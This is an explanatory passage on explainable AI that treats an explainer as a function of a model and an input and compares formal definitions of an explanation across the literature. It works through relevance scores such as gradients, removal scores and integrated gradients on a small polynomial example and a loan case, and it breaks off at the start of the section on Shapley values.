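# Explainable AI as a function: what an explainer takes in, what it returns, and what that leaves out

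## The basic setup: a model, an explainer and an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learned models understandable to people. A bank may use such a model to score loan applications, a hospital to flag patients who probably have diabetes, and a court to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The model returns a number or a label, usually without a reason. XAI methods add an explanation, such as a heatmap over a scan, a ranking of the entries on a loan form, a short rule, or a similar past case. These methods look very different, but in a large share of them, a second procedure takes the trained model and a case of interest and returns an object that a person should be able to understand.

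The model is a function f: X → Y from a set X of possible inputs to a set Y of outputs. An input x is usually a list of d numbers, x = (x1, …, xd), each of which is a feature, such as income, age, blood glucose or the brightness of one pixel. The output may be a real number, such as a predicted house price, or a class label, such as "approve" or "refuse". With two classes, f often computes a real-valued score whose sign decides the label. A learning algorithm produces f by training on a dataset of inputs with their correct outputs, adjusting the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the predictions fit the data well enough. Explanation starts after training. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) "consider the function f as given".

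The explainer is a second function, E. It takes f and an input x and returns an explanation, E(f, x). The set of all objects that E may return is its explanation space. Unlike f, E has a function as one of its arguments. A computer program can take f as an argument in one of two ways. It can call f on selected inputs and record the outputs, or it can use f's internal parameters and derivatives. One of the simplest explainers in the literature is the gradient explainer, which Günther and colleagues write as E_grad(f, x0) = ∇f(x0). For each feature, it returns the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone moves slightly away from its value in x0. An input with d features yields d numbers, so the explanation space is R^d, the set of all lists of d real numbers.

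The form has no obvious inventor, and several groups use their own notation for it. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) define an explainer as e: X × F → E, where F is the class of functions to which the model belongs and E is "the set of possible explanations". Günther and colleagues instead use E for the explainer itself. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses g(f, x), which returns a list of d importance scores. Other papers change the arguments. In *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026) give the explainer the input and its predicted label, leaving f implicit. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) replaces the input with a question about the model.

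The explanation space is a design choice, and Plumb and colleagues base it on whether people understand what it means for a feature to change. They do for semantic features, such as income or the concentration of a chemical. A useful explanation for these features predicts how the output would change if the input changed, so it is a small function g: X → Y, typically a linear one. People can't attach a meaning to one pixel getting slightly darker, so for images Plumb and colleagues use a vector in R^d that marks the influential parts of the input. *X-SHIELD* (2024) defines an explanation as a matrix with one number for each pair of feature and output, and Günther and colleagues also allow small decision trees, regions of the input space, and single points with some special property.

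This form is therefore very permissive. An explainer that answered every query with "the computer considered your application carefully" would have the right type, since it takes f and x and returns an object. Günther and colleagues, who are concerned with legal rights to an explanation such as the one in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, insist that a developer may not invent an explanation and that any explanation must be "grounded in the decision function and the data point". Listing f and x as arguments makes this grounding possible but does not ensure it.

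A mathematical function returns exactly one value for each argument, but some explanation methods allow many answers. For example, a counterfactual explanation is an altered input that would have received a different output, and a refused loan applicant may have dozens of these (a higher income, a smaller loan, some mixture of the two). Günther and colleagues therefore define the set of all admissible explanations of f at x0 and treat E(f, x0) as one member of that set. Some rule, even an arbitrary one, then has to select the member.

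### Why the explainer is auxiliary

The explainer E is an auxiliary function that does not change the model f. For example, LIME, a popular explainer from 2016, generates many altered copies of an input x, calls f on each of them, and looks for a simple function g whose outputs are close to those of f near x. In Plumb and colleagues' formulation, LIME picks the g that minimises the average squared gap between g and f near x, plus a penalty for complexity. LIME only calls f, so f returns the same output for every input after the run as before, even if g approximates it poorly. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) also defines the model and the explanation separately, with f as the function that a fixed model computes and the explanation as another, simpler model that approximates f on some region of the input space.

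The method that Plumb and colleagues themselves propose, Explanation-based Optimization or ExpO, is a good contrast, because it does change f. ExpO intervenes in training. Ordinary training picks the f that minimises the average of a prediction loss L(f, xi, yi) over the N training examples. ExpO minimises the average of

L(f, xi, yi) + γ · R(f, N_xi),

where R is large when f is hard to explain in the neighbourhood N_xi of the example, and γ > 0 sets how much this counts against accuracy. In their experiments the resulting models were easier to explain: the fit between model and local explanation improved by at least 25% on seven standard regression datasets and a medical classification task, and predictions became slightly more accurate too. But these gains come from having a different model. Once ExpO has produced it, an explainer such as LIME runs on the new f in the usual way and alters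 nothing.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Papers on XAI nearly always describe f as a black box, but they use the term in two different senses. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, apply it to a model whose parameters and architecture "are hidden from the end-user". Their typical case is a commercial web service, where the customer sends an input and receives a result but never sees the model. The opposite is a white box, whose parameters and architecture are known, though Das and Rad add that knowing them does not by itself make a model explainable.

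A model can also be called a black box because people cannot understand it, whether or not it is secret. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) considers a predictor a black box because "the reasoning behind the function is not understandable by humans", though its abstract uses the term more loosely for systems that hide their internal logic. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes both meanings, defining a black box as a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Some models are both. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is proprietary, but Rudin cites evidence that it is not complicated.

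Hidden models and incomprehensible models need different remedies. If the only problem is that a model's owner hides it, publishing the model solves the problem. But a large neural network with published parameters remains incomprehensible to the people who download it, and even to the engineers who trained it. A model can also be hidden from some people and not others, as when a web service's developer can inspect its model but its customers cannot.

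We want an explainer E because the model is hard to understand, but if the model is also hidden, E has less information to use. Rudin notes that with a complicated but open model, an outsider at least knows the variables and the model's form and can try to analyse its parts, whereas a proprietary model may not even be open to queries. The gradient explainer needs derivatives, which someone outside the company can only approximate by calling f many times. LIME needs only those calls, so an outsider can't use either method if the owner forbids them.

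### Local, global and post-hoc

The explanation E(f, x) is local, meaning that it concerns the model's output for one input x. A global explanation concerns the whole model, so the explainer takes only f. For Guidotti and colleagues, global interpretability means that a person can follow the entire reasoning leading to all the possible outcomes, while local interpretability means that they can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. A local explainer may still use other inputs, as LIME does when it samples points near x, as long as it explains the output for x.

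Confusing local and global explanations can lead to mistakes, as the definitions in *Null importance* (2026) show. A feature xj is globally null if f does not depend on it anywhere, meaning that some function g of the remaining features satisfies f(x) = g(x without xj) for every x in X. It is locally null at x if such a g exists for all inputs in some small neighbourhood of x. For example, the function max(x1, x2) returns the larger of two numbers. At the input (5, 1) the output is 5, and raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 leaves it at 5, so x2 is locally null there. At (1, 5) the output is x2, so changing x2 changes the output. "The second feature makes no difference" is therefore correct as a local explanation at (5, 1) but false as a statement about the model. A globally null feature, however, is locally null at every input.

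Mannocci and colleagues mention GLocalX, a method that merges many local explanations into a single global explanation of the model.

An explainer is post-hoc if it works on an already trained model without changing it. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a decision tree small enough to read from top to bottom. Mannocci and colleagues instead describe post-hoc explanation as analysing a model after it has made its predictions. The difference matters little for a local explanation, but a global explanation can be produced before any particular prediction, so the end of training is the better marker. Post-hoc methods appeal to practitioners because they let them keep their most accurate model and add the explainer afterwards. But Plumb and colleagues point out that when the model and explainer come from two unconnected steps, nothing guarantees an explanation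 of decent quality.

### The thing explained, the process and the result

In everyday English, "explanation" can mean the act of explaining or the words it produces, and XAI uses the word in both senses. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) tries to remove this ambiguity with two Latin terms from the philosophy of science. The explanandum is the thing to explain, and the explanans is the output that explains it. The handbook reserves "explanation" for the process that leads from one to the other, and requires that this process help a person understand. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate XAI methods, adopts these terms and observes that an explanation in this sense is mathematically a function from explanandum to explanans. Its example is GradCAM, an algorithm that marks the regions of an image that were important for a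 neural network's classification.

| | Term in Palacio and colleagues | Term from here on | GradCAM example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing explained | explanandum | model f and input x | a network's classification of one image |
| Process | explanation | explainer, E | the GradCAM algorithm |
| Result | explanans | explanation, E(f, x) | the heatmap |

From here on, "explanation" means the result an explainer produces. This follows Plumb and colleagues and Günther and colleagues, but not Palacio and colleagues. The thing explained can also be narrower than a model and an input. *Terminology & Notation*, a page from DFKI, the German research centre behind the review, represents it as a triple of model, input and output label, so "why cat?" and "why dog?" are separate requests about the same picture.

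Separating the process from its result helps when judging an explanation. Suppose a GradCAM heatmap highlights the grass behind a cow and ignores the cow. The network may rely on the grass, in which case the model is flawed and the heatmap is accurate. Or the network may rely on the cow, and GradCAM has marked the wrong region. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that a person with only the heatmap cannot tell these cases apart. A sensible-looking heatmap can also mislead, because a faulty process can make a flawed model look sound. The researchers also note that different XAI algorithms may return conflicting explanations for the same model and input, which would be hard to state if one word covered both the algorithm and its output.

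The function E returns a result such as a heatmap or a list of numbers. Palacio and colleagues add a step outside E, which they call interpretation. A person has to assign meaning to the result, starting with conventions as basic as whether red stands for high or low values. Interpretation depends on what the person already knows, and it may not lead to understanding.

### A running example

A function small enough to work through by hand makes it easier to compare explainers. Let

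f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2^4

and take the input (1, 1), where f = 2·1 + 1·1^4 = 3. The input space is the plane R^2 and the output is a single real number. This f is a black box in neither sense, since the whole formula is in view and anyone who remembers school algebra can follow it. That is its advantage as a test case: one can hold any explanation of the 3 against the formula, which is seldom possible with a neural network.

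The function is simple but not trivial. Neither feature is null, globally or at (1, 1). The first term involves only x1, but the second multiplies the two features, so the effect of changing x2 depends on x1. The function also bends sharply in x2. From (1, 1), doubling x1 gives f(2, 1) = 6, while doubling x2 gives f(1, 2) = 18. We can speak of training data only if we imagine that a learning algorithm arrived at this formula from a set of examples.

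Someone who asks "Why 3?" may want to know how much of the 3 is due to x1 being 1 and how much to x2 being 1. They may instead want to know which training example, or which other input, compared with (1, 1), best accounts for the 3. Or they may want to know how the model computed the 3, including what intermediate values arose between (1, 1) and the output and how each produced the next.

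## What the explainer takes as input: definitions compared

Few published definitions of an explanation use exactly the two arguments of E(f, x). Some add a dataset or the model's output, and some add the person who receives the explanation or the question they asked. Others leave the model implicit.

Suppose a bank's model f takes four features of a loan application (income, existing debt, years in the current job, postcode) and returns a number, and the bank refuses the loan if the number is negative. For one refused application x, an explainer E returns the scores (−0.2, −0.9, +0.3, −0.6), where a negative score marks a feature that pushed the output towards refusal. The applicant wants to know what she can do about the refusal, while the developer who maintains f wants to know whether the model is sound. Both receive the same scores, because E(f, x) depends only on f and x. But the applicant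 can hardly change her postcode, and nobody has told her what −0.6 measures. The developer may take the same number as a sign that f uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity.

### One black box, three problems

Guidotti and colleagues' survey divides black-box explanation into three problems. In each, the explainer takes both a black box f and a dataset D of n labeled records. X → Y denotes the set of functions from inputs to outputs, and X^n × Y^n denotes the set of such datasets.

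In model explanation, the task is to find a function of the type

(X → Y) × (X^n × Y^n) → (X → Y).

The explainer takes f and D and returns a second predictor c, which must imitate f as a whole and be simple enough for people to understand. Another function, of type (X → Y) → explanation space, then turns c into the explanation, for instance by drawing it as a decision tree.

Outcome explanation begins with a function of the same type, but here c only has to account for a single decision. The input x comes in at the next step, through a function of the type

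(X → Y) × (X → Y) × X → explanation space.

This function takes f, c and x, and might return the one path through a decision tree that x follows.

Inspection does without the substitute predictor. Its function has the type

(X → Y) × (X^n × Y^n) → V,

where V is the set of possible visual or textual representations. A typical result is a plot of how f's predictions change as one feature varies. (Guidotti and colleagues also define a fourth problem, the design of a transparent model, which has no black box among its arguments.)

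Outcome explanation is the closest of these to E(f, x), since it concerns one input. In its type signature, however, the step that builds c does not take x. LIME needs x at that step because it fits its simple function to points near x. Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019) correct this without comment in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, where their restated definition has some process construct c from the black box at a specific location x.

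The dataset supplies inputs on which to compare c with f. Guidotti and colleagues measure how well c imitates f by fidelity, which scores c against f's predictions rather than the true labels. Most of the methods they review use the training data to build explanations, although the people who want an explanation generally do not have that data. Some explainers also need it because they return training examples. The survey leaves aside whether the explainer can query f at will or has only a fixed set of recorded decisions, and whether all the features that f uses are known. Guidotti and colleagues found too little on either point in the literature of the time.

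None of these types includes a person. The survey does say that someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simpler explanation than someone with time to study a loan decision, and that a domain expert may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model. But its definitions require only that the output be understandable, with no function argument specifying who has to understand it.

The division into problems still helps with the loan case. The scores concern one application, so they belong to outcome explanation. They don't answer the developer's question, which is about how f as a whole treats postcode across many applicants. The applicant's question is about the outcome, so the scores address the right problem, but in a form she can't use. Guidotti and colleagues' types don't distinguish explanations by whether the recipient can use them.

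### Scores by definition

Das and Rad define an explanation much more narrowly, as additional information that describes how important or relevant an input's features are to a particular output class. They write it as a map E: R^d → R^d, with the model and the class held fixed. The explanation then has the same shape as the input, with a value for each pixel of an image or each word of a text.

This definition excludes rules, similar past cases and diagrams of the model's inner workings, more by its wording than by the type it specifies. For example, if f would approve the refused application with its debt halved, the altered application is a counterfactual. It is again a list of four numbers, so it has the right type, but it describes another application rather than the importance of anything. Das and Rad do not keep to the definition themselves. Just before it, they describe explanations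 as extra information that offers insight into a specific decision or into the internal functioning of the whole model, and their introduction allows for surrogates such as decision trees. The narrow definition suits the heatmaps from eight algorithms that their survey goes on to compare, but it is best read as a definition of one kind of explanation.

The definition also settles the loan case too quickly. The applicant and the developer have both received relevance scores for the class "refuse", so by this definition both have received an explanation, even though it helps only one of them.

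### The model's output as an argument

Wolf and colleagues treat an explanation as combining the input with the output. Their explainer is a function g: X × Y → G, where G is the explanation space, and the explanation at x is g(x, f(x)). In one of their examples, a sentence justifies the label "broccoli" for a photograph by mentioning a green colour, a flowering head and a thick stem. The sentence depends on the image, which shows these features, and on the label, because they are known properties of broccoli.

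The function g does not take the model as an argument because each g belongs to one particular model. Wolf and colleagues distinguish the explanation, the function g that generates explanations for one model, and the algorithm that produces g when given a model. Fixing f in E(f, x) leaves a function of x alone, which is g with the output f(x) already filled in. An explainer that has f and x can compute f(x), so passing it the output as well adds no information.

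The setup defines two exact properties. An explaining function is *valid* if the explanation alone is enough to recover the model's output. Formally, some function t: G → Y must keep the average loss between t(g(x, f(x))) and f(x) at or below a small number ε0. With class labels, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so ε0 limits the share of inputs on which t gets the model's label wrong.

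The running example f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2^4 shows how an explainer can fail this test. Its gradient is (3, 4) at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but its output is 3 at the first point and −3 at the second. No t can give the correct output for both, so the gradient explainer is not valid if both kinds of input are common. If x2 is positive in every input that occurs, however, the gradient does determine the output. Validity therefore depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on f and the explainer.

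An explaining function is *complete* if nothing independent of the explanation would let anyone predict the output. Take any function of the input that shares at most ε bits of information with the explanation, meaning that knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other by at most ε bits. Wolf and colleagues call g (ε, α)-complete if every attempt to predict f(x) from such a function has an average loss of at least α. (Researchers also use "completeness" for an unrelated property, the requirement that relevance scores add up to a certain total.)

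For a model with two labels, validity implies completeness. Suppose that g is valid, so some t recovers the label from the explanation with few mistakes, and let s be a piece of information about the input that is almost independent of the explanation, sharing at most ε bits with it. The recovered label is computed from the explanation alone, and computation cannot add information, so s also shares at most ε bits with the recovered label. Since that label nearly always equals f(x), s can share only slightly more than ε bits with f(x). When the two labels are equally common, f(x) contains one bit, and predicting it reliably takes most of that bit. Any prediction based on s must therefore be wrong on a noticeable share of inputs, which is what completeness requires.

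The argument holds only if the labels are reasonably mixed. If a model refuses 99% of applicants, someone who knows nothing about an application can guess "refused" and be right 99% of the time.

Both properties are weaker than their names suggest. An explanation that only repeats the prediction satisfies both. The function t must exist, but nobody has to be able to compute it, so an explanation in cipher is as valid as the same explanation in English. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this. They hope that people will understand the members of G, but they hold that this cannot be formalised because human understanding has not been fully modelled.

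In the loan case, validity is a property of the explainer over all the bank's applications, and it does not depend on who reads the vector. The developer can probably reconstruct the refusal from the scores. The applicant already knows the bank refused her, so reconstructing the decision does not help her.

Wolf and colleagues also connect explanations to the layers of a neural network, the steps that turn an input into an output. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its representation of the input. A representation is consistent with an explaining function if two inputs with similar explanations always have similar representations. It is explainable if inputs with similar representations always have similar explanations. If one layer's representation is consistent, so is that of every later layer, including the output. Explainability extends the other way, to every earlier layer and the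 input itself.

Both results assume that a layer can increase the distance between two representations by at most a fixed factor, and the proofs consist of multiplying these factors together. The guarantees may therefore be too loose to be useful in a deep network. If ten layers can each double a distance, the guarantee after the tenth is 1,024 times looser than before the first.

### Evidence, hypotheses and audiences

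Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, split the explainer in two to address the problem that a correct output of E may mean nothing to the person who receives it. An extractor ξ collects evidence e = ξ(x, f(x), f), such as gradients, parameters or a set of queried predictions. An interpretation g then gives the evidence a meaning. The explanation is g(e, x, f(x), f), or g(e, f) if it concerns the whole model. The explanation has to answer a why-question from the user, but the question is not one of the arguments.

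For Rizzo and colleagues, an interpretation is a hypothesis about how the model uses the evidence, and it should be testable. Palacio and colleagues instead use the term for a recipient's making sense of a finished result. Attention weights show why testing matters. Many language models compute these weights to decide how strongly each word of a text should count in the next step of the calculation. Researchers commonly interpreted a word's weight as its importance for the output, until experiments contradicted that interpretation, even though the weights themselves were correct.

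The same applies to models that look transparent. In a linear model, the size of a coefficient depends on the feature's units. If the bank records income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds, the income coefficient becomes a thousand times larger, but the model's predictions don't change. Rizzo and colleagues therefore accept the usual reading of coefficients, as how much each feature contributes, only for normalised features, meaning features on a common scale.

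They also sketch a way to score a whole explanation,

Φ = Σ w_i · φ_i.

The sum runs over the steps of the model's computation that involve the evidence, φ_i is the accuracy of the interpretation for step i, and w_i is how much the evidence bears on that step. For attention, they estimate w_i from the attention layer's share of the model's parameters. This seems no more than a template, since they leave open how to obtain φ_i, and a layer's parameter count is a crude guide to what the layer does.

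The split is still useful for the loan case, where the vector is evidence. The applicant may interpret −0.9 as "if I pay off my debt, the bank will approve me", and the developer may interpret −0.6 as "my postcode feature lowered the output for this application". These are different claims about f, so one may be true and the other false. Anyone with access to f can test the applicant's claim by running f on her application with the debt set to zero.

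Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, go further and deny that relevance scores are explanations. They define an explanation as a representation of a model in a language L, for an audience A and a purpose P. It consists of a hypothesis about what some part of the model does and evidence for that hypothesis. Relevance scores contain no hypothesis, so they can at most be evidence for one.

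Separating a claim from its evidence lets one explanation serve several audiences. Merry and colleagues compare this to medicine, where a patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate, without reading the clinical trials that a pharmacologist would want to check. Their equivalent example for a model is the claim that one component produces a U-shaped risk curve with its minimum at age 50, which a doctor can use even after forgetting calculus. The evidence is the formula β1·(age − 50)^2 + β0 with β1 > 0, whose first derivative is zero at 50 and whose second derivative is positive.

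Verification also depends on the audience, since Merry and colleagues consider a claim verifiable if it can be checked by a method the intended audience accepts as adequate, whether a proof, an experiment or a computation. They defend this by pointing to scientific peer review, which remains sound even though different communities apply different standards. Their standard for verification is lenient in the case of the loan applicant, who may accept the bank's word because she has no means of judging anything better. Their definition of an explainable model partly makes up for this by separately requiring the representation to be accurate, a requirement that does not depend on the audience.

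Merry and colleagues' definition also doesn't fit her question, because it has no argument for a single input. They want to test whether whole models are inherently explainable, so they explain the model. The definition fits the developer's purpose much better. She could turn the postcode score into a hypothesis about f, such as "applicants from these districts receive lower outputs, other things equal", and collect evidence across many applications.

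### Why this rather than that?

Rizzo and colleagues cite Miller's 2019 survey of explanation in the social sciences for the view that explanations answer why-questions. People who ask why something happened often mean why it happened rather than some unstated alternative. In the running example, the answer to "Why 3?" depends on that alternative. If the question is "Why 3 rather than 0?", the answer should cite x1, because f(1, x2) = 2 + x2^4 never falls below 2, whatever x2 is. If the question is "Why 3 here, when the output is 18 at (1, 2)?", the answer should cite x2, the only feature that differs between the two inputs.

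The contrast can be another output or another input, and the choice affects which features can answer the applicant's question. If she asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, her income, with its score of −0.2, may be part of the answer. If she asks why the bank refused her but approved a colleague with the same income, income can't explain the difference. E(f, x) returns the same vector for both questions unless the explainer also takes the contrast as an argument.

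Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, writes the contrast into a formal question. GFGE stands for General Framework for Generating Explanations, and its questions have four parts: a type (why, why not, what if, how to, or a general pattern), a target, a contrast, and any constraints that the person sets. The question, the audience and the context then guide a procedure with five roles:

- Data interpretation establishes what the features mean and which of them can change.
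- Model interpretation reads off a rule or parameter that the model really uses.
- Output interpretation records what the model returns, including its answers to further queries.
- Post-hoc analysis adds anything that takes extra work, such as fitting LIME's simple function.
- Aggregation selects from these findings and words them for the audience, without adding claims of its own.

If a method like LIME produced the loan vector, the scores come from post-hoc analysis, and model interpretation is not involved because nobody looked inside f. Data interpretation should include the fact that the applicant can reduce her debt but cannot easily change her postcode. If she asks how to get a loan and nobody has recorded this fact, Zhong would mark the evidence as missing, even if the scores are correct.

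In Zhong's definition, the audience affects only aggregation. Zhong holds the rest of the evidence fixed for a given question and context, so the applicant and the developer receive the same findings in different words if they ask the same question. They seldom do, so most of the difference between their explanations comes from their questions.

Zhong presents the framework mainly as a way to describe methods. Fitting a method into the five roles does not show that its explanations are faithful to the model, understood by anyone, or useful. The role assignments in the examples are Zhong's own, and Zhong accepts that low agreement among independent coders would count against the framework.

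An explainer that takes a question as one of its arguments may still be unable to answer it. *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) lists seven questions that a user, Alice, might reasonably ask after her spam filter marks an email as spam. Among them are why the filter marked this email, how the filter works, why its verdict differs from her own opinion, and what distinguishes spam from normal email. The paper argues that current algorithms can answer only the questions that reduce to one core question, which is how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret. The question of what distinguishes spam from normal email is about email in general, so information about f can't settle it if the filter is wrong. The loan applicant has a similar problem if she asks whether the refusal was fair, because the answer requires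 a standard of fairness that f does not contain.

Even "why did the filter mark this email?" is ambiguous. Renftle and colleagues point out that Alice may want an explanation that does not rely on the prediction, as she would if the filter had not yet returned one. Such an explanation cannot use f(x), which rules out counterfactuals because they have to change the prediction. Wolf and colleagues' g(x, f(x)) takes the prediction as an argument, so it applies to requests made after the prediction.

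### The value of an explanation for a decision

A definition can also account for the recipient by considering what she decides instead of what she understands. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as a signal computed from x and f(x) and value it by how much it improves a specified decision. The decision task consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility for each pair of action and state.

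In Guo and colleagues' medical example, a physician decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, and leaving the patient alone is worth 0.5 either way. An ideal decision-maker performs the biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate that full use of the patient's features raises the ideal decision-maker's expected utility by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what she achieves without any information about the patient. This is the most any explanation could add. For an actual physician, they distinguish the part of that gain that her own judgement does not already capture from the measured effect of showing her the explanation.

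Guo and colleagues first show that an ideal decision-maker who has the features and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. The explanation is a function of those two inputs, so it cannot contain any further information about the patient. If explanations help physicians, it must be because people fail to extract everything that the features contain. In practice, explanations may not help much. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

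Guo and colleagues also compare four explanations by how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from each one on its own. The most similar case with the same predicted label and the most similar case with a different label each offered more gain than the scores from LIME or from SHAP, another method that assigns a number to each feature. All four offered much less than the features themselves. They caution that this ranking may not match how well the explanations work with people.

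The result about the ideal decision-maker depends on what she is uncertain about. It assumes that f is fixed and that she already knows how inputs, predictions, explanations and states of the world are related. The bank's developer, however, may not know what f computes. Suppose the developer knows only that f(1, 1) = 3. The running example satisfies this, but so does the function 3·x1, whose gradient at (1, 1) is (3, 0). When the gradient explainer returns (3, 4), she can rule out 3·x1, which she could not do from the input and output alone.

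In the loan case, Guo and colleagues' approach gives the same vector of scores one value for the applicant's decision and another for the developer's. The applicant chooses between reapplying now, paying off debt first and trying another bank, while the developer chooses between keeping f and retraining it. The scores may help a good deal with one of these decisions and not at all with the other.

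### What a recipient costs

Software engineers have included the recipient in the definition of an explanation. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare four such definitions. The strictest requires an explanation to make any representative of a target group understand some aspect of a system in a given context. Under that definition, if one loan applicant in the target group still didn't understand, the bank would have explained nothing. Leue and colleagues' own definition is milder and requires only that the information *contributes* to a representative's understanding, in a context and with a goal. This avoids the absurd result, but almost any true statement about f seems to contribute to somebody's understanding.

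| Source | What the explanation depends on | What it is | Where the recipient comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues, outcome explanation | f, dataset, x | any understandable account of one decision | nowhere |
| Das and Rad | x, for a fixed f and class | one score per feature | nowhere |
| Wolf and colleagues | x and f(x), for a fixed f | a blend of input and output | nowhere |
| Rizzo and colleagues | evidence, x, f(x), f | an interpretation of the evidence | asks the why-question |
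| Merry and colleagues | f, audience, language, purpose | a hypothesis with evidence | has to understand it and accept the method of checking |
| Zhong | f, x, question, audience, context | an account with a record of its evidence | asks the question, shapes the wording |
| Guo and colleagues | x and f(x), for a fixed f | a signal | makes the decision that gives it value |
| Leue and colleagues | system, group member, context, goal | information | has to understand more than before |

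If a definition leaves out the recipient, we cannot state what went wrong for the loan applicant, who received a correct vector that was useless to her. But including the recipient makes every claim about an explanation partly a claim about people, which is harder to check. Anyone with access to f can rerun an explainer and see whether it returns the same scores. Finding out whether applicants understand the scores takes a study with applicants, and its result may not carry over to another bank, wording or group of customers. A failure is also harder to trace, since the scores may be wrong, the letter may be badly written, or the reader may have been in a hurry. Guo and colleagues' method reduces this vagueness but requires data on true outcomes and an agreed utility function, and few banks could specify a rejected applicant's utility function.

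A question is much easier to add to the explainer's input than a recipient. Its contrast and constraints can be ordinary arguments, as in E(f, x, q), and running f shows whether the answer is right. For example, if the question is "Which reduction in debt alone would have led to approval?", the bank can check a proposed answer by running f once on the altered application, before asking any applicant whether she can use it.

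## Feature importance: relevance scores for the input

A relevance explainer returns one number, called a relevance score, for each input feature. The score measures how much the feature mattered for one output, and its sign usually shows whether the feature raised or lowered that output. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give the example of a neural network that predicts a low strength for a batch of concrete. The scores for the batch's low cement content and short age favour a low prediction, while the score for its large quantity of blast furnace slag has the opposite sign. With several outputs, the scores form a matrix. For a linear model g(x) = Ax + b, the explanation in *X-SHIELD* is the matrix of coefficients A.

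In a nonlinear model, a feature's effect depends on how much the feature changes and on the values of the other features, so one number can't describe it fully. Most methods therefore use only one kind of change to the input. The running example f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2^4, with output 3 at (1, 1), shows how much the scores depend on that choice.

### Small changes and removals

The gradient explainer scores feature i by the derivative ∂f/∂xi at x, which measures the effect of a very small change in that feature. In the running example the derivatives are 2 + x2^4 and 4·x1·x2^3, so the scores at (1, 1) are (3, 4). Many practitioners multiply each derivative by the feature's value, because in a linear model a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. Both features equal 1 here, so the scores stay at 3 and 4, and their sum, 7, is more than double the output.

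A gradient can also be zero for a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 there and 0 at x = 0.

Another option is to remove the feature and record how far the output falls. But a model with d inputs always needs d numbers, so something has to stand in for the missing value. The substitute comes from a baseline x′, a reference input that represents absence, such as a black image or an average loan applicant. The removal score of feature i is

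f(x) − f(x with xi replaced by x′i).

With baseline (0, 0), removing x1 takes the output from 3 to f(0, 1) = 0, and removing x2 takes it to f(1, 0) = 2, so the scores are (3, 1). They add up to 4, but the output at (1, 1) is only 3 higher than at the baseline. The term x1·x2^4 equals 1 at (1, 1) and vanishes when either feature becomes 0, so both scores include it.

Scoring features by removing them one at a time can also understate their importance. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), replacing either feature with 0 leaves the output at 1, so both features score 0.

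For images, researchers usually cover a whole patch of pixels at a time, a method called occlusion. Like LIME, it requires only calls to f.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, starts at the baseline and moves all the features towards their values in x at once, along a straight line. When a fraction α of the journey is complete, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). The score of feature i is

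(xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

the average derivative along the line multiplied by the distance that the feature travels. In the running example, with baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points (α, α). The derivative for x1 is 2 + α^4, which averages 2.2, and the derivative for x2 is 4·α^4, which averages 0.8.

The scores (2.2, 0.8) add up to 3, the difference between f(1, 1) and f(0, 0). Scores computed this way always add up to f(x) − f(x′). At each point on the line, the output's rate of change is a sum of one term per feature, the feature's derivative times its distance. Adding up the whole rate along the line gives f(x) − f(x′), and adding up one feature's term gives its score. The requirement that scores add up to this difference is the sum rule, known in the literature as completeness or efficiency.

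A program has to replace the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of relevance scores on tabular data, uses 50 steps and takes the gradient at the end of each. On the running example, this gives about (2.21, 0.84). The total is 3.05, so the sum rule holds only approximately.

The straight line is also a choice, because other paths obey the sum rule but can give different scores. If x1 moves from 0 to 1 first, the output rises to 2, and moving x2 then raises it to 3, so the scores are (2, 1). If x2 moves first, it adds nothing because x1 is still 0, and x1 then adds 3, so the scores are (3, 0).

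### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the features could move. The average of (2, 1) and (3, 0) is (2.5, 0.5). Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In XAI the features are the players, and a value function v(S) gives the output when only the features in the set S are present. In the simplest version, every other feature takes its baseline value. The score of feature i is

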